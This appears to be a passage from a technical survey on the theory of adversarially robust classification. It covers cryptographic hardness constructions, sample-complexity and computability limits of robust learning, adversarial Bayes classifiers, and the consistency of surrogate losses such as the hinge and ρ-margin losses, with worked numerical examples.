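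### An erasable label and a secret key

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) builds such a task from a pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code. The pseudorandom function F_k maps a string x to one bit. Anyone who knows the key k can compute it quickly, but without the key no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its values from coin flips. The code, Enc, turns a message into a longer string of m bits. A fast decoder can recover the message even after an adversary flips any m/8 of those bits.

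An example of class b, where b is 0 or 1, is the string

(b, Enc(x, F_k(x) ⊕ b)),

where x is uniformly random and "⊕ b" flips the preceding bit if b = 1. The first bit gives away the class but an adversary can erase it with a single flip. The rest of the string also determines the class, but only for someone who can compute F_k.

For a toy version, let x = 1011 and k = 0110, and let F_k(x) be the parity of the bits of x at the positions where k has a 1. Those bits are 0 and 1, so F_k(x) = 1. An example of class 1 stores the opposite bit, so its message is 10110. If the code writes each bit three times, the full example is

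1 111 000 111 111 000.

The adversary changes the first bit to 0. Somebody with the key ignores that bit, decodes the rest by majority within each block, computes F_k(1011) = 1, sees that the stored bit is 0 and concludes that the class is 1. (Tripling corrects only one flip per block, so the actual construction uses a better code.)

Without an adversary, the task is trivial, because a classifier can output the first bit. Under attack, the learner must predict F_k(x) at an input that its sample almost certainly does not contain. If an efficient learner could do this with 60% accuracy, one could use it to test whether an unknown function f is pseudorandom or truly random. One would build training examples from f, run the learner, and measure its accuracy on fresh inputs with the first bit set to 0. The accuracy would be 60% if f were F_k, but about 50% if f were truly random, because each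 new value would be an independent coin flip. The learner would therefore distinguish F_k from a random function, which contradicts the definition of F_k.

The parity in the toy example is not pseudorandom, since Gaussian elimination recovers an n-bit key from roughly n examples. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Degwekar and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions a minimal assumption in cryptography. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect it.

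The obstacle here is computation rather than data. With n-bit keys there are at most 2^n robust classifiers of the kind just described, one per key, so by the bound for finite classes robust ERM needs only (n·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, or about 9,300 for n = 128 and ε = δ = 0.01. But robust ERM over this class means finding a key that fits the sample, and trying every key would take up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. A polynomial-time method that worked for every n would break the pseudorandom function.

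Voting over several classifiers does not help, because the argument holds for any efficient classifier the learner returns. Tolerance does not help either, because the attack that defeats every efficient learner uses at most one flip, even though the benchmark classifier withstands m/8.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, obtain a similar separation from any class that is hard to learn in the ordinary PAC sense. They write each input bit 2k + 1 times and append the label. The majority in each block survives any k flips, so a robust classifier exists. An efficient robust learner for the new task could be used to learn the original class, by training it on converted examples and then converting each new input with an arbitrary bit in place of the unknown label. The robust classifier is right even if that bit is wrong. Hard classes exist if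 one-way functions do, so assuming a hard class is no stronger than assuming one-way functions.

### Factoring and noisy codewords

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave the first separation that covered all polynomial-time learners. The learner's task is to distinguish uniformly random strings from the output of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, again with an erasable label bit. The generator repeatedly squares a number modulo N = pq, where p and q are secret primes. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues analyse, it outputs the parity of each result and then the last number in full.

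For example, with N = 77, repeatedly squaring 4 modulo N gives 16, 25, 9 and 4. The output is the parities of the first three numbers, 0, 1 and 1, followed by the number 4. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can efficiently work backwards from this 4. Of its four square roots modulo 77, only 9 is also a square, and repeating the step gives 25 and then 16. The parities of 16, 25 and 9 match the output. A long random string almost always fails this check.

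Bubeck and colleagues assume that it is hard to recognise squares modulo N without knowing N's factors (the quadratic residuosity problem). Degwekar and colleagues describe this assumption as the hardness of factoring. An efficient factoring algorithm would break the construction in either case.

Degwekar and colleagues also found a gap in the 2018 paper's claim that the factors give an efficient classifier robust to large perturbations. The known check works only if the last number is intact. If the adversary has flipped a few bits, the classifier must try every possible correction. In a string of 10,000 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ ways to flip three bits and about 3 × 10³³ ways to flip ten. Efficient robustness is therefore known only for a constant number of flips. Adding an error-correcting code repairs the construction.

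The label bit is the least natural part of these tasks, and a second construction by Degwekar and colleagues removes it. Class 0 consists of random codewords of a linear code, the 8n-bit strings that pass a certain set of parity checks. Class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination recovers the code from enough clean examples, so a learner can classify clean inputs and generate new ones.

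The adversary flips a small random set of bits. Under the learning parity with noise assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a slightly corrupted codeword of a random linear code from a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so an efficient learner also cannot distinguish the corrupted codewords in one class from the fully flipped ones in the other.

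The secret is a set of n sparse parity checks, each on the same odd number t of bits, where t is below √n/3. With overwhelming probability, no bit occurs in more than t checks. A clean codeword passes every check, and flipping all its bits makes it fail every check because t is odd. An adversary who changes √n bits alters at most t√n outcomes, which is fewer than n/3, so the number of failed checks still identifies the class. For n = 3,600 and t = 19, changing 60 bits alters at most 1,140 of the 3,600 outcomes. Under the same assumption, an efficient learner cannot find these sparse checks, because it cannot distinguish the code from a random one.

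One can also remove the secret by replacing F_k with a function g that no efficient algorithm computes noticeably better than by guessing. The resulting task has a robust classifier but no efficient robust classifier. A random g has this property with high probability, so the result needs no cryptographic assumption. On this task, robust ERM over efficient classifiers cannot find a good one, because every efficient classifier has a robust risk of nearly 1/2 or more.

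| Task | Secret | Flips that an efficient robust classifier withstands | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator output or random string | factors of N | a constant number, as far as is known | quadratic residuosity or factoring |
| Encoded pseudorandom bit | key k | m/8 of m bits | one-way functions |
| Codeword or flipped codeword | sparse parity checks | about √n of 8n bits | learning parity with noise |
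| Encoded hard function | none | no efficient robust classifier exists | none |

### The objection that these tasks are artificial

These constructions put the label in one pixel and an encrypted copy in the others. No photograph has this structure, so the constructions may not be relevant to image classification. Degwekar and colleagues respond with a converse, which derives cryptography from the hardness of robust learning. Suppose that a robust classifier exists for some task, but that one efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. When this adversary perturbs samples from both classes, the robust classifier still separates the two resulting distributions, but no efficient algorithm can learn to do so. By a known theorem, two such distributions yield a one-way function if they can be sampled efficiently. Under further conditions, they yield a weak form of public-key encryption.

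Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if natural image tasks gave rise to cryptography. They suggest the optimistic interpretation that an efficient algorithm, as yet undiscovered, can find a robust classifier for natural tasks whenever one exists. In replying this way, they largely accept the objection.

The converse is also too narrow to support this interpretation, because it requires a single adversary that works against all learners, whereas attacks on trained networks adapt to the network. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against adaptive attacks also implies one-way functions, so a natural task might be hard to learn robustly without yielding a one-way function. If one-way functions exist, an artificial task is still enough to show that no polynomial-time method learns robustly on every task that has an efficient robust classifier, but it is weak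 evidence about why a particular image network fails.

Computational hardness can also work against the attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, attach a digital signature to each input and let the classifier reject inputs whose signature does not match. Damaging perturbations exist, but finding one requires forging a signature. The classifier still does badly under the usual robust loss, because the supremum includes perturbations that nobody could find in practice. Garg and colleagues respond to the charge that their task is ad hoc by arguing that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help a defender at all, and that an attacker on any high-dimensional input has exponentially many changes to search. They leave open whether the approach works for images.

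### Monotone conjunctions under bit flips

Under a different definition of robust error, robust learning on Boolean inputs can also fail for lack of data, however much computing power the learner has. Let c be the true classifier on strings of n bits, and let the adversary flip up to ρ bits. The robust loss used so far compares h(z), the prediction on the altered input z, with c(x), the label of the original input x. Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) instead compare h(z) with c(z), the true label of the altered input.

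This definition compares the prediction on an altered input with that input's own true label, so the true classifier c always has a robust risk of zero. Under the usual definition, which uses the original input's label, a parity function has a robust risk of 1 even when it is the true classifier, because flipping one bit can change its value on any input. However, the training sample does not contain the true labels of altered inputs, so a learner cannot in general compute its empirical robust risk under this definition.

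Under this definition, allowing a single bit flip rules out a learner that works for every distribution. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the true classifier outputs either the first bit or the second. Every sample fits both classifiers, but flipping one of the two bits makes them disagree. Any h disagrees with one of them on the flipped input, so its robust risk is at least 1/2 against at least one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every class except trivial ones, which contain either one function or two that differ on every input.

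Robust learning of monotone conjunctions can fail even under the uniform distribution. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when all the variables in some chosen set are 1. Take n = 100 and two conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, on disjoint sets of 40 variables. A random input satisfies each conjunction with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a million examples will almost certainly all have the label 0 under both. But in at least half of all inputs, 20 or more of the variables of c₂ are already 1. An adversary who can flip 20 bits can set the rest to 1, which makes c₂ output 1 while c₁ almost always still outputs 0. Whatever hypothesis the learner returns, its average robust risk over the two targets is about 1/4 or more.

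If ρ grows faster than log n, no polynomial sample size is enough. Gourdeau later proved that the required sample size grows at least as fast as 2^ρ, even if the learner can also ask for the labels of points near its training examples. The bound also applies to larger classes, including halfspaces.

With ρ of order log n, a simple algorithm succeeds. It starts with the conjunction of all n variables and drops any variable that is 0 in a positive example, so it never drops a variable of the target. Under the uniform distribution, if the target has only order log n variables, positive examples are common enough that a polynomial sample removes every surplus variable and leaves exactly the target. If the target is much longer, the adversary can rarely reach an input that satisfies it. For ρ = 10 and a target with 60 variables, the adversary can do so from about 8 inputs in 100 million. From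 any other input, the target and the learner's conjunction both output 0 on everything the adversary can reach. Gourdeau and colleagues prove the result for all distributions in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

The negative result does not hold for the usual robust loss. There are 2^n monotone conjunctions, so v is at most n for every ρ, and robust ERM needs a sample of order at most (n + log(1/δ))/ε². In the example with 100 variables, the conjunction of all of them has a usual robust risk below one in a billion, because the adversary can make it output 1 only if the input has at least 80 ones. A learner that outputs this conjunction therefore has very low risk even though it has learned almost nothing about the target.

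### When no algorithm computes robust ERM

Exhaustive search computes the robust loss, however slowly, if the input space is finite, but there may be no algorithm that computes it if the input space is infinite. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner study this problem in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024). They assume that each classifier is a program and that a program can also decide whether z belongs to U(x). The ordinary loss is then always computable, since it compares two labels, but computing the robust loss may require a search through infinitely many z.

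In one example, the robust loss is computable but robust ERM is not. Let T₁, T₂, … be a list of all computer programs, each run without input. The inputs to classify are pairs (i, k) with k = 0, 1, 2, …, so each program has its own row of inputs. The classifier h_{i,j} outputs +1 on (i, 0), (i, 1), …, (i, j) and −1 everywhere else. The class contains all the h_{i,j} and has VC dimension 1.

The set U((i, 0)) contains (i, 0) and every (i, k) for which T_i is still running after k steps. For k ≥ 1, U((i, k)) contains (i, k), and also (i, 0) if T_i is still running after k steps. We can decide membership in these sets by running T_i for k steps. The robust loss is also computable. For instance, h_{i,j} has robust loss 1 on the example (i, 0) with label +1 exactly when T_i is still running after j + 1 steps.

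Suppose robust ERM is trained on this one example. If T_i halts at step 5, the perturbation set consists of (i, 0), …, (i, 4), and h_{i,4} has robust loss 0. If T_i never halts, the set is all of row i. Every h_{i,j} then errs at (i, j + 1), and classifiers from other rows err at (i, 0), so the smallest possible robust loss is 1. A program that computed robust ERM could therefore be used to decide whether T_i halts, by evaluating the robust loss of its output. Turing proved that no program can decide this for all i, so no program computes robust ERM for this class.

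A computable proper agnostic learner would solve the same problem. If the distribution puts all its mass on (i, 0) with label +1, every sample consists of copies of that example. The learner's output has robust loss 0 or 1 on this distribution, so for ε below 1 the output must attain the minimum robust loss. Proper agnostic learning is possible here if the learner need not be computable, because the margin class also has VC dimension 1.

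The realizable setting causes no difficulty, because a program can go through the classifiers one by one, compute their robust losses and stop at the first with no robust error on the sample. This search ends if the sample is robustly realizable, but otherwise runs forever without reporting failure. The usual reduction from agnostic to realizable learning fails because its first step, robust ERM on the full sample, is not computable for this class. Searching all subsets of the sample in parallel for the largest one that some classifier fits robustly does not help, because the learner cannot rule out that a larger subset will eventually succeed. For learners that receive examples one at a time, *Computable universal online learning* (2025) similarly proves that computable learning on realizable sequences does not imply computable agnostic learning.

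The example excludes only proper learners, since the constant classifier +1, which is outside the class, has zero robust loss on (i, 0) whether or not T_i halts. Gourdeau and colleagues rule out improper agnostic learners with a different class and three examples per logical formula. Example A has label +1 and probability 1/2, B has label +1 and probability 1/6, and C has label −1 and probability 1/3. B always lies in the perturbation set of C, so no classifier is robust on both. The perturbation sets of A and C overlap exactly when the formula has a proof. The best classifier then accepts a robust error on C, at a risk of 1/3, whereas if there is no proof it accepts one on B, at a risk of 1/6. The label that a near-optimal classifier assigns to B therefore shows whether the formula is provable, which no algorithm can decide in general.

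Conversely, robust ERM can be computable when the robust loss is not. In another of their classes, computing the robust loss of some members would decide whether a formula has a proof, but for each such member there is another whose robust loss is computable and never higher. Robust ERM can restrict its search to these alternatives, and the class is properly learnable even in the agnostic setting.

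## Surrogate losses and the best achievable robust classifier

Learners minimise surrogate losses because minimising the number of robust errors is intractable for halfspaces and most richer classes. Using a surrogate is safe only if lowering the robust surrogate risk also lowers the robust risk. Theorists usually study this condition for minimisation over all measurable functions, so that any failure is due to the loss and not to a restricted class or a finite sample.

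### The adversarial Bayes classifier

Without an adversary, the best possible classifier is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely label at each input separately. Under attack, the label at a point z affects the robust loss of every example whose perturbation set contains z, so labels can no longer be chosen independently. An adversarial Bayes classifier is any classifier with the lowest robust risk among all measurable classifiers. Frank (2024) recounts in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that one always exists for closed norm balls, but there may be several.

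One of Frank's examples has inputs between −1 and 1, with density (1 − x)/3 for positive examples and (1 + x)/6 for negative ones. Two thirds of the examples are positive, and the Bayes classifier outputs +1 to the left of 1/3. Now let the adversary move inputs by up to r. A classifier that outputs +1 to the left of b fails on the positive examples to the right of b − r and on the negative examples to the left of b + r. Moving b slightly to the right saves positive examples near b − r and loses negative ones near b + r, so at the best b the two densities are equal:

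(1 − (b − r))/3 = (1 + (b + r))/6, which gives b = (1 + r)/3.

The robust risk of this classifier is (2/9)(1 + r)². The constant classifier +1 has a robust risk of 1/3 at every radius, so it is better once r exceeds √1.5 − 1, or about 0.225. Frank shows that no other classifier has a lower robust risk than the better of these two. Increasing r from 0 to 0.1 moves the boundary from 0.333 to 0.367 and raises the lowest achievable robust risk from 0.222 to 0.269.

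The boundary can also move by more than the radius. Suppose both classes are equally likely and Gaussian with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class. The Bayes classifier outputs +1 between −1.36 and 1.36. By Frank's formula, the adversarial Bayes classifier at r = 0.5 outputs +1 between −2.35 and 2.35, so each boundary point moves by about 0.99.

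Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound this movement for small radii r in any dimension. They measure it by the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' positive regions, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. Within a bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most of order √r if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners, and at most of order r if it is smooth. The theorem requires continuous densities whose difference grows at least linearly with distance from the Bayes boundary. On such data, the best robust classifier at a small enough radius is nearly as accurate as the Bayes classifier on unperturbed inputs, so a large loss of accuracy at that radius must come from the hypothesis class, the sample or the training method.

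### A sequence that minimises the surrogate and fails on every example

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Frank's 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds gives a version of the counterexample in which both labels are equally likely and the inputs of both classes are uniform on the ball of radius r around the origin. The adversary can move each input by up to r. Since the labels are independent of the inputs, no classifier has a robust risk below 1/2, and either constant classifier achieves 1/2.

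Let f_n equal 1/n everywhere except at the origin, where it equals −1/n. Every input lies within r of the origin, so the adversary can move any positive example to the origin, where f_n is negative. It can move any negative example to a nonzero point, where f_n is positive. The adversary can therefore make f_n misclassify every example, so the robust risk of f_n is 1 for every n.

For a decreasing loss φ, the worst loss on each example is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0). If φ is convex, φ(0) is also the lowest possible robust surrogate risk. At every point x, convexity gives

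(φ(f(x)) + φ(−f(x)))/2 ≥ φ(0),

so even the ordinary surrogate risk cannot be lower, and the function f = 0 attains this value. The sequence therefore minimises the surrogate risk while its robust risk stays at 1. With the hinge loss, f_1000 has a robust surrogate risk of 1.001, and the minimum is 1.

A continuous surrogate barely changes when f changes sign near zero, but the robust error depends only on that sign. The limit f = 0 is not a problem, because it is a constant classifier if zero counts as the label −1. However, the robust error of a sequence of functions approaching f = 0 can stay above the optimum even as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. In ordinary classification, if every exact minimiser of the surrogate risk is optimal, then any sequence that approaches the minimum surrogate risk also approaches the optimal classification error.

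### The criterion of Frank and Niles-Weed

Let φ be continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, with limit 0 at infinity. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that φ is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when

inf over a of (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 < φ(0).

The left side is the lowest expected loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely. The criterion therefore requires a function value of 0 to have a strictly higher expected loss than some other value at such an input.

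For the hinge loss, the average on the left is 1 for every a between −1 and 1 and larger outside that interval. Since φ(0) is also 1, the hinge loss does not satisfy the condition. The ρ-margin loss, the ramp loss from the Rademacher bounds, falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = ρ. It satisfies the condition because at a = ρ the average is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, which is below φ(0) = 1. On the counterexample, f_n has a robust ρ-margin risk of 1, twice that of the constant function ρ, so f_n no longer minimises the surrogate risk.

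| Loss φ(t) | φ(0) | Lowest average of φ(a) and φ(−a) | Consistent for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − t) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(t−1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The inequality in the counterexample rules out every convex loss. Non-convexity alone is not enough, because the sigmoid also fails: φ(a) + φ(−a) is 1 for every a. Shifting the sigmoid to the right raises its value at 0. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that such shifted losses are consistent, and the criterion confirms it.

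The proof that the criterion suffices relies on a duality theorem. Suppose the adversary moves each example by at most r before the learner chooses a function, making the resulting ordinary learning problem as hard as possible. Then the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the shifted data equals the lowest robust surrogate risk on the original data. A sequence f_n that minimises the robust surrogate risk must therefore nearly minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the shifted data, and the shifted point x′ must become nearly the worst perturbation of x for f_n.

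Under the criterion, function values close to 0 give an expected loss above the minimum whatever the label probabilities, so f_n stays outside some interval from −c to c on almost all the shifted data. Suppose f_n classifies a positive example correctly at x′ but incorrectly somewhere else in U(x). Then f_n(x′) is above c, so the loss at x′ is at most φ(c), while the worst loss over U(x) is at least φ(0), which is strictly larger. Because x′ is nearly the worst perturbation, such a gap can occur on only a vanishing fraction of examples. Almost all the robust errors of f_n are therefore errors on the shifted data, and ordinary consistency makes those errors as rare as possible.

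### Convexity against consistency

For a linear function w·x, the worst margin y(w·x) − r‖w‖_* is concave in w. A decreasing convex loss of this margin is therefore convex in w and can be minimised by standard algorithms, but no such loss meets the criterion. The ρ-margin loss does, but it is flat wherever the worst margin is negative, so the examples on which the current classifier fails contribute no gradient. Because agnostic learning is hard, no algorithm can minimise the ρ-margin loss over halfspaces under ℓ2 attack in time polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/ρ, unless NP = RP.

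The conflict is partly due to the convention that f changes label at 0. Frank credits Li and Telgarsky (2023) with a bound for convex losses that applies when the learner may choose this threshold. For the hinge loss, the random-threshold argument that Hanneke and Shaeiri use for vote shares gives such a bound. Clipping f to the interval from −1 to 1 never raises its hinge loss. If the learner then draws the threshold uniformly from that interval, the classifier fails on each example with probability equal to half the robust hinge loss of the clipped f. The best threshold therefore has a robust risk of at most half the robust hinge risk.

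Let R* be the lowest robust risk of any measurable classifier. A function that takes the values ±1 according to an adversarial Bayes classifier has a robust hinge risk of 2R*, so the lowest robust hinge risk is at most 2R*. Hence

(robust risk of f at its best threshold) − R* ≤ (excess robust hinge risk of f)/2

for every distribution. In the counterexample, the threshold −1/2 turns every f_n with n > 2 into the constant classifier +1, whose robust risk is optimal. A learner can choose the threshold on held-out data. This repairs the hinge loss over all measurable functions but does not make the problem over halfspaces easy, because the best linear function for the hinge loss can have a far higher robust risk than the best halfspace.

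### When a convex loss is consistent for a given distribution

The criterion concerns consistency for every distribution, so a loss that fails it may still be consistent for most of them. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) identifies which ones, for data with a probability density. A convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification, such as the hinge or logistic loss, is adversarially consistent for such a distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

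Two adversarial Bayes classifiers with +1 regions A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every measurable set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also the +1 region of an adversarial Bayes classifier. Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense. In the counterexample, both constant classifiers are optimal, and their +1 regions are the empty set and the whole space. The region where f_n is positive lies between these two sets but has robust risk 1, so the constant classifiers are not equivalent.

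The definition has to allow for differences that do not affect robust risk. In another of Frank's examples, negative examples have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and positive examples have density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At r = 1/8, the constant classifier +1 is optimal, with a robust risk of 0.1. Relabelling any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 as −1 leaves the robust risk unchanged, because the adversary can push almost every negative example out of that interval and cannot push positive examples into it. However, relabelling the whole interval halves the ordinary risk on unperturbed inputs, from 0.1 to 0.05.

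Frank's one-dimensional examples show how often uniqueness fails.

| Distribution | Radii at which the hinge loss is consistent |
|---|---|
| Densities (1 − x)/3 and (1 + x)/6 | all except about 0.225 |
| Equally likely Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and equal variance | r < 1 |
| Equally likely Gaussians with equal means and different variances | all |
| Uniform inputs on [−1, 1], label +1 with probability 1/4 left of 0 and 3/4 right of 0 | none above 0 |

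In the first row, uniqueness fails only at the radius where the threshold classifier and the constant classifier tie. In the second row, the threshold at 0 is optimal for r < 1, but for r ≥ 1 the adversary can make the two classes indistinguishable and both constant classifiers are optimal.

The fourth distribution looks harmless, and its Bayes classifier is unique. But for any r up to 1/3, a threshold at b, with b between −r and r, has a robust risk of

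1/8 + (3/8)(b + r) + 1/8 + (3/8)(r − b) = 1/4 + 3r/4.

This does not depend on b, so a range of thresholds is optimal, though they are not equivalent. They tie because the label probabilities are constant on each side of a jump.

The shifted data from the duality theorem provide another test of uniqueness. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, under some optimal shift, the set of inputs where both labels are equally likely has probability zero. For the Gaussians with means −1 and 1, an optimal shift at r < 1 moves the means to −(1 − r) and 1 − r. The labels are then equally likely only at 0, which has probability zero. In the original counterexample, both classes already have the same distribution, so the labels are equally likely everywhere.

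Frank describes the original counterexample as atypical and hopes that uniqueness holds at small radii for sufficiently regular distributions with a unique Bayes classifier, but no general theorem establishes this. There is also no general method for finding all adversarial Bayes classifiers in more than one dimension, so one usually cannot check uniqueness for a realistic data set.

### How fast the robust risk falls

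Consistency only guarantees convergence in the limit. A surrogate risk bound states how small the excess robust risk must be for a given excess surrogate risk. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed proved the simplest possible bound:

R(f) − R* ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*,

where R_φ is the robust surrogate risk and R_φ* its infimum over all measurable functions. The ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and its lowest robust risk equals R*, so the inequality follows by subtraction.

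In 2025 Frank extended such bounds to the losses that adversarial training uses. If some classifier has zero robust risk, the excess robust risk is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0), because each robust error involves a perturbation whose loss is at least φ(0). The factor 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss and about 1.44 for the logistic loss.

With noisy labels, the bound depends on how close to evenly balanced the labels are after the optimal shift. Suppose that on the shifted data the probability of the label +1 always differs from 1/2 by at least α. For the hinge loss, Frank's theorem then gives

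R(f) − R* ≤ ((3 + √5)/(4α)) · (R_φ(f) − R_φ*).

The uniform distribution in the last row of the table shows the effect of the condition. If an empty gap of width at least 2r separates its two halves, the unperturbed distribution is already an optimal shift, so α = 1/4 and the factor is about 5.2. Without the gap, the hinge loss is not consistent. The unperturbed labels are equally unbalanced in both cases, so low label noise in the data is not enough for consistency.

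If the labels on the shifted data come arbitrarily close to balance but are exactly balanced only with probability zero, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on how much probability lies near balance. For Gaussians with variance 1 and means −0.5 and 0.5, and an attack radius of r = 0.25, the bound guarantees only that an excess hinge risk of one in a million keeps the excess robust risk below about 0.11. The guarantee vanishes as r approaches 0.5, where uniqueness fails. Frank attributes at least one constant factor in the bound to the proof technique and leaves open whether the bounds are optimal, so actual convergence may be much faster.

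### Calibration and restricted classes

In practice, learners minimise over a restricted class F of real-valued functions, such as linear functions or networks of a fixed size. A loss is F-consistent if, for every sequence in F whose surrogate risk converges to its infimum over F, the robust risk also converges to its infimum over F. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) argues that consistency over all measurable functions is not relevant to learning with such a class.

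*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) studies F-consistency and the simpler property of calibration. A surrogate loss is calibrated if it meets the consistency condition at each input separately, meaning that for every input x and every probability of the label +1 at x, functions that nearly minimise the expected surrogate loss at x also nearly minimise the expected robust loss at x. In ordinary classification over all measurable functions, calibration and consistency are equivalent for continuous margin losses, because one function can take its best value at every input simultaneously. This argument fails for robust classification because perturbation sets overlap.

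Calibration and consistency are nevertheless equivalent over all measurable functions for the losses that Frank and Niles-Weed consider. Meunier and colleagues had shown that an adversarially calibrated loss cannot have a minimum of (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 at a = 0, and this condition is equivalent to the criterion for consistency. Over a restricted class, calibration does not guarantee consistency.

Suppose the inputs are real numbers, r = 0.1, and F contains only the functions x and −x. Every label is +1, and the input is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and −0.9 with probability 0.4. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 gives the following values.

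| Function | Robust loss at 0.2 | Robust loss at −0.9 | Robust risk | ρ-margin loss at 0.2 | ρ-margin loss at −0.9 | ρ-margin risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| −x | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

The surrogate ranks the two functions correctly at each input. Averaged over the inputs, however, it favours −x, which has the higher robust risk, because the large margin at −0.9 reduces the surrogate loss more than the small margin at 0.2 does. A loss that is consistent over all measurable functions can therefore fail over F. The same failure occurs at r = 0, where the surrogate risks are 0.88 and 0.64, so the restriction to F is enough to cause it.

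Awasthi and colleagues show that robust versions of convex losses are not even calibrated for several common classes, including generalised linear models and networks with one hidden layer. They show that other losses, such as the ρ-margin loss, are calibrated, but that many of these are still not consistent. This refuted a claim by Bao and colleagues (2020) that their calibrated losses are consistent for linear functions. The bound with factor 1 proves that the robust ρ-margin loss is consistent over all measurable functions, so the negative result cannot cover that case, although Awasthi and colleagues summarise the result as covering every continuous surrogate when nothing is assumed about the distribution.

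Whether a surrogate loss is consistent also depends on how errors are defined at f(x) = 0. Awasthi and colleagues count f(x) = 0 as wrong for both labels, which Meunier and colleagues consider unsuitable for studying consistency. If a single input has two equally likely labels, f = 0 minimises the hinge loss. Under this convention, f = 0 has error 1, while any nonzero value has error 1/2. The hinge loss would then be inconsistent even without an adversary.

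Awasthi and colleagues prove that, when F attains the surrogate's overall minimum, the ρ-margin loss is F-consistent for linear functions and its robust version is F-consistent for networks with one hidden layer. F does not attain this minimum in the example with x and −x, because the constant function 1 has a surrogate risk of 0. Their simulations support the need for such an assumption.

### Finite samples and non-parametric rules

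A finite-sample guarantee requires control of the surrogate risk itself. If a surrogate bound holds with factor K and the learner returns f̂ from F, then

R(f̂) − R* ≤ K · [ (R_φ(f̂) − inf_F R_φ) + (inf_F R_φ − R_φ*) ].

Rademacher bounds control the first bracket if training comes close to the minimum over F on the sample. The second bracket is the approximation error, which depends only on F. For convergence to R*, F must grow with the sample, but slowly enough that the Rademacher bounds still tend to zero. Frank reports that Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the approximation error.

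The form of the surrogate bound also affects the sample size needed. If the first bracket falls like 1/√m and K is constant, reaching an excess robust risk of ε takes a sample of order 1/ε². Frank reports a result by Frongillo and Waggoner that for losses with enough curvature, even the ordinary bound is at best a square root. The surrogate risk must then be within order ε² of its minimum, which by the same calculation takes a sample of order 1/ε⁴. How adversarial surrogate bounds interact with sample complexity has not been studied.

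Non-parametric rules, which do not fix a class of limited size in advance, can avoid surrogates. With two labels and norm balls of radius r as perturbation sets, robust ERM over all functions can be solved in polynomial time. Two examples with opposite labels conflict if they are at most 2r apart, because their balls then overlap. The lowest possible number of robust errors is the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no conflict. Since conflicts only join positive to negative examples, a standard matching algorithm can find these examples.

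The one-nearest-neighbour rule, trained on the remaining examples, is then an exact robust ERM. Any perturbation z of a remaining example x lies within r of x and more than r from every remaining example with the opposite label, so its nearest neighbour has the correct label. If the distance D between the two classes exceeds 2r, the algorithm removes nothing. The rule then classifies every point of U(x) correctly if some training example of the same class lies within D − 2r of x. For a new x, the probability of this tends to 1 as the training set grows, so the robust risk tends to 0.

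Classes that overlap need a more careful analysis. Frank and Niles-Weed note that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in papers from 2020 and 2021, used different techniques to study when non-parametric methods are robustly consistent. Morris and colleagues analyse robust ERM over all labelings of the training inputs, with an adversary who can move an input only to other training inputs within distance r. Once the sample size is of order r^(−Ck), where k is the dimension of the inputs and C is a constant between 3/2 and 3, the resulting positive region is, with high probability, as close to the Bayes classifier's as their bounds for infinite data allow. For r = 0.1 and C = 2, this is 10⁴ examples in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten, before constant factors.
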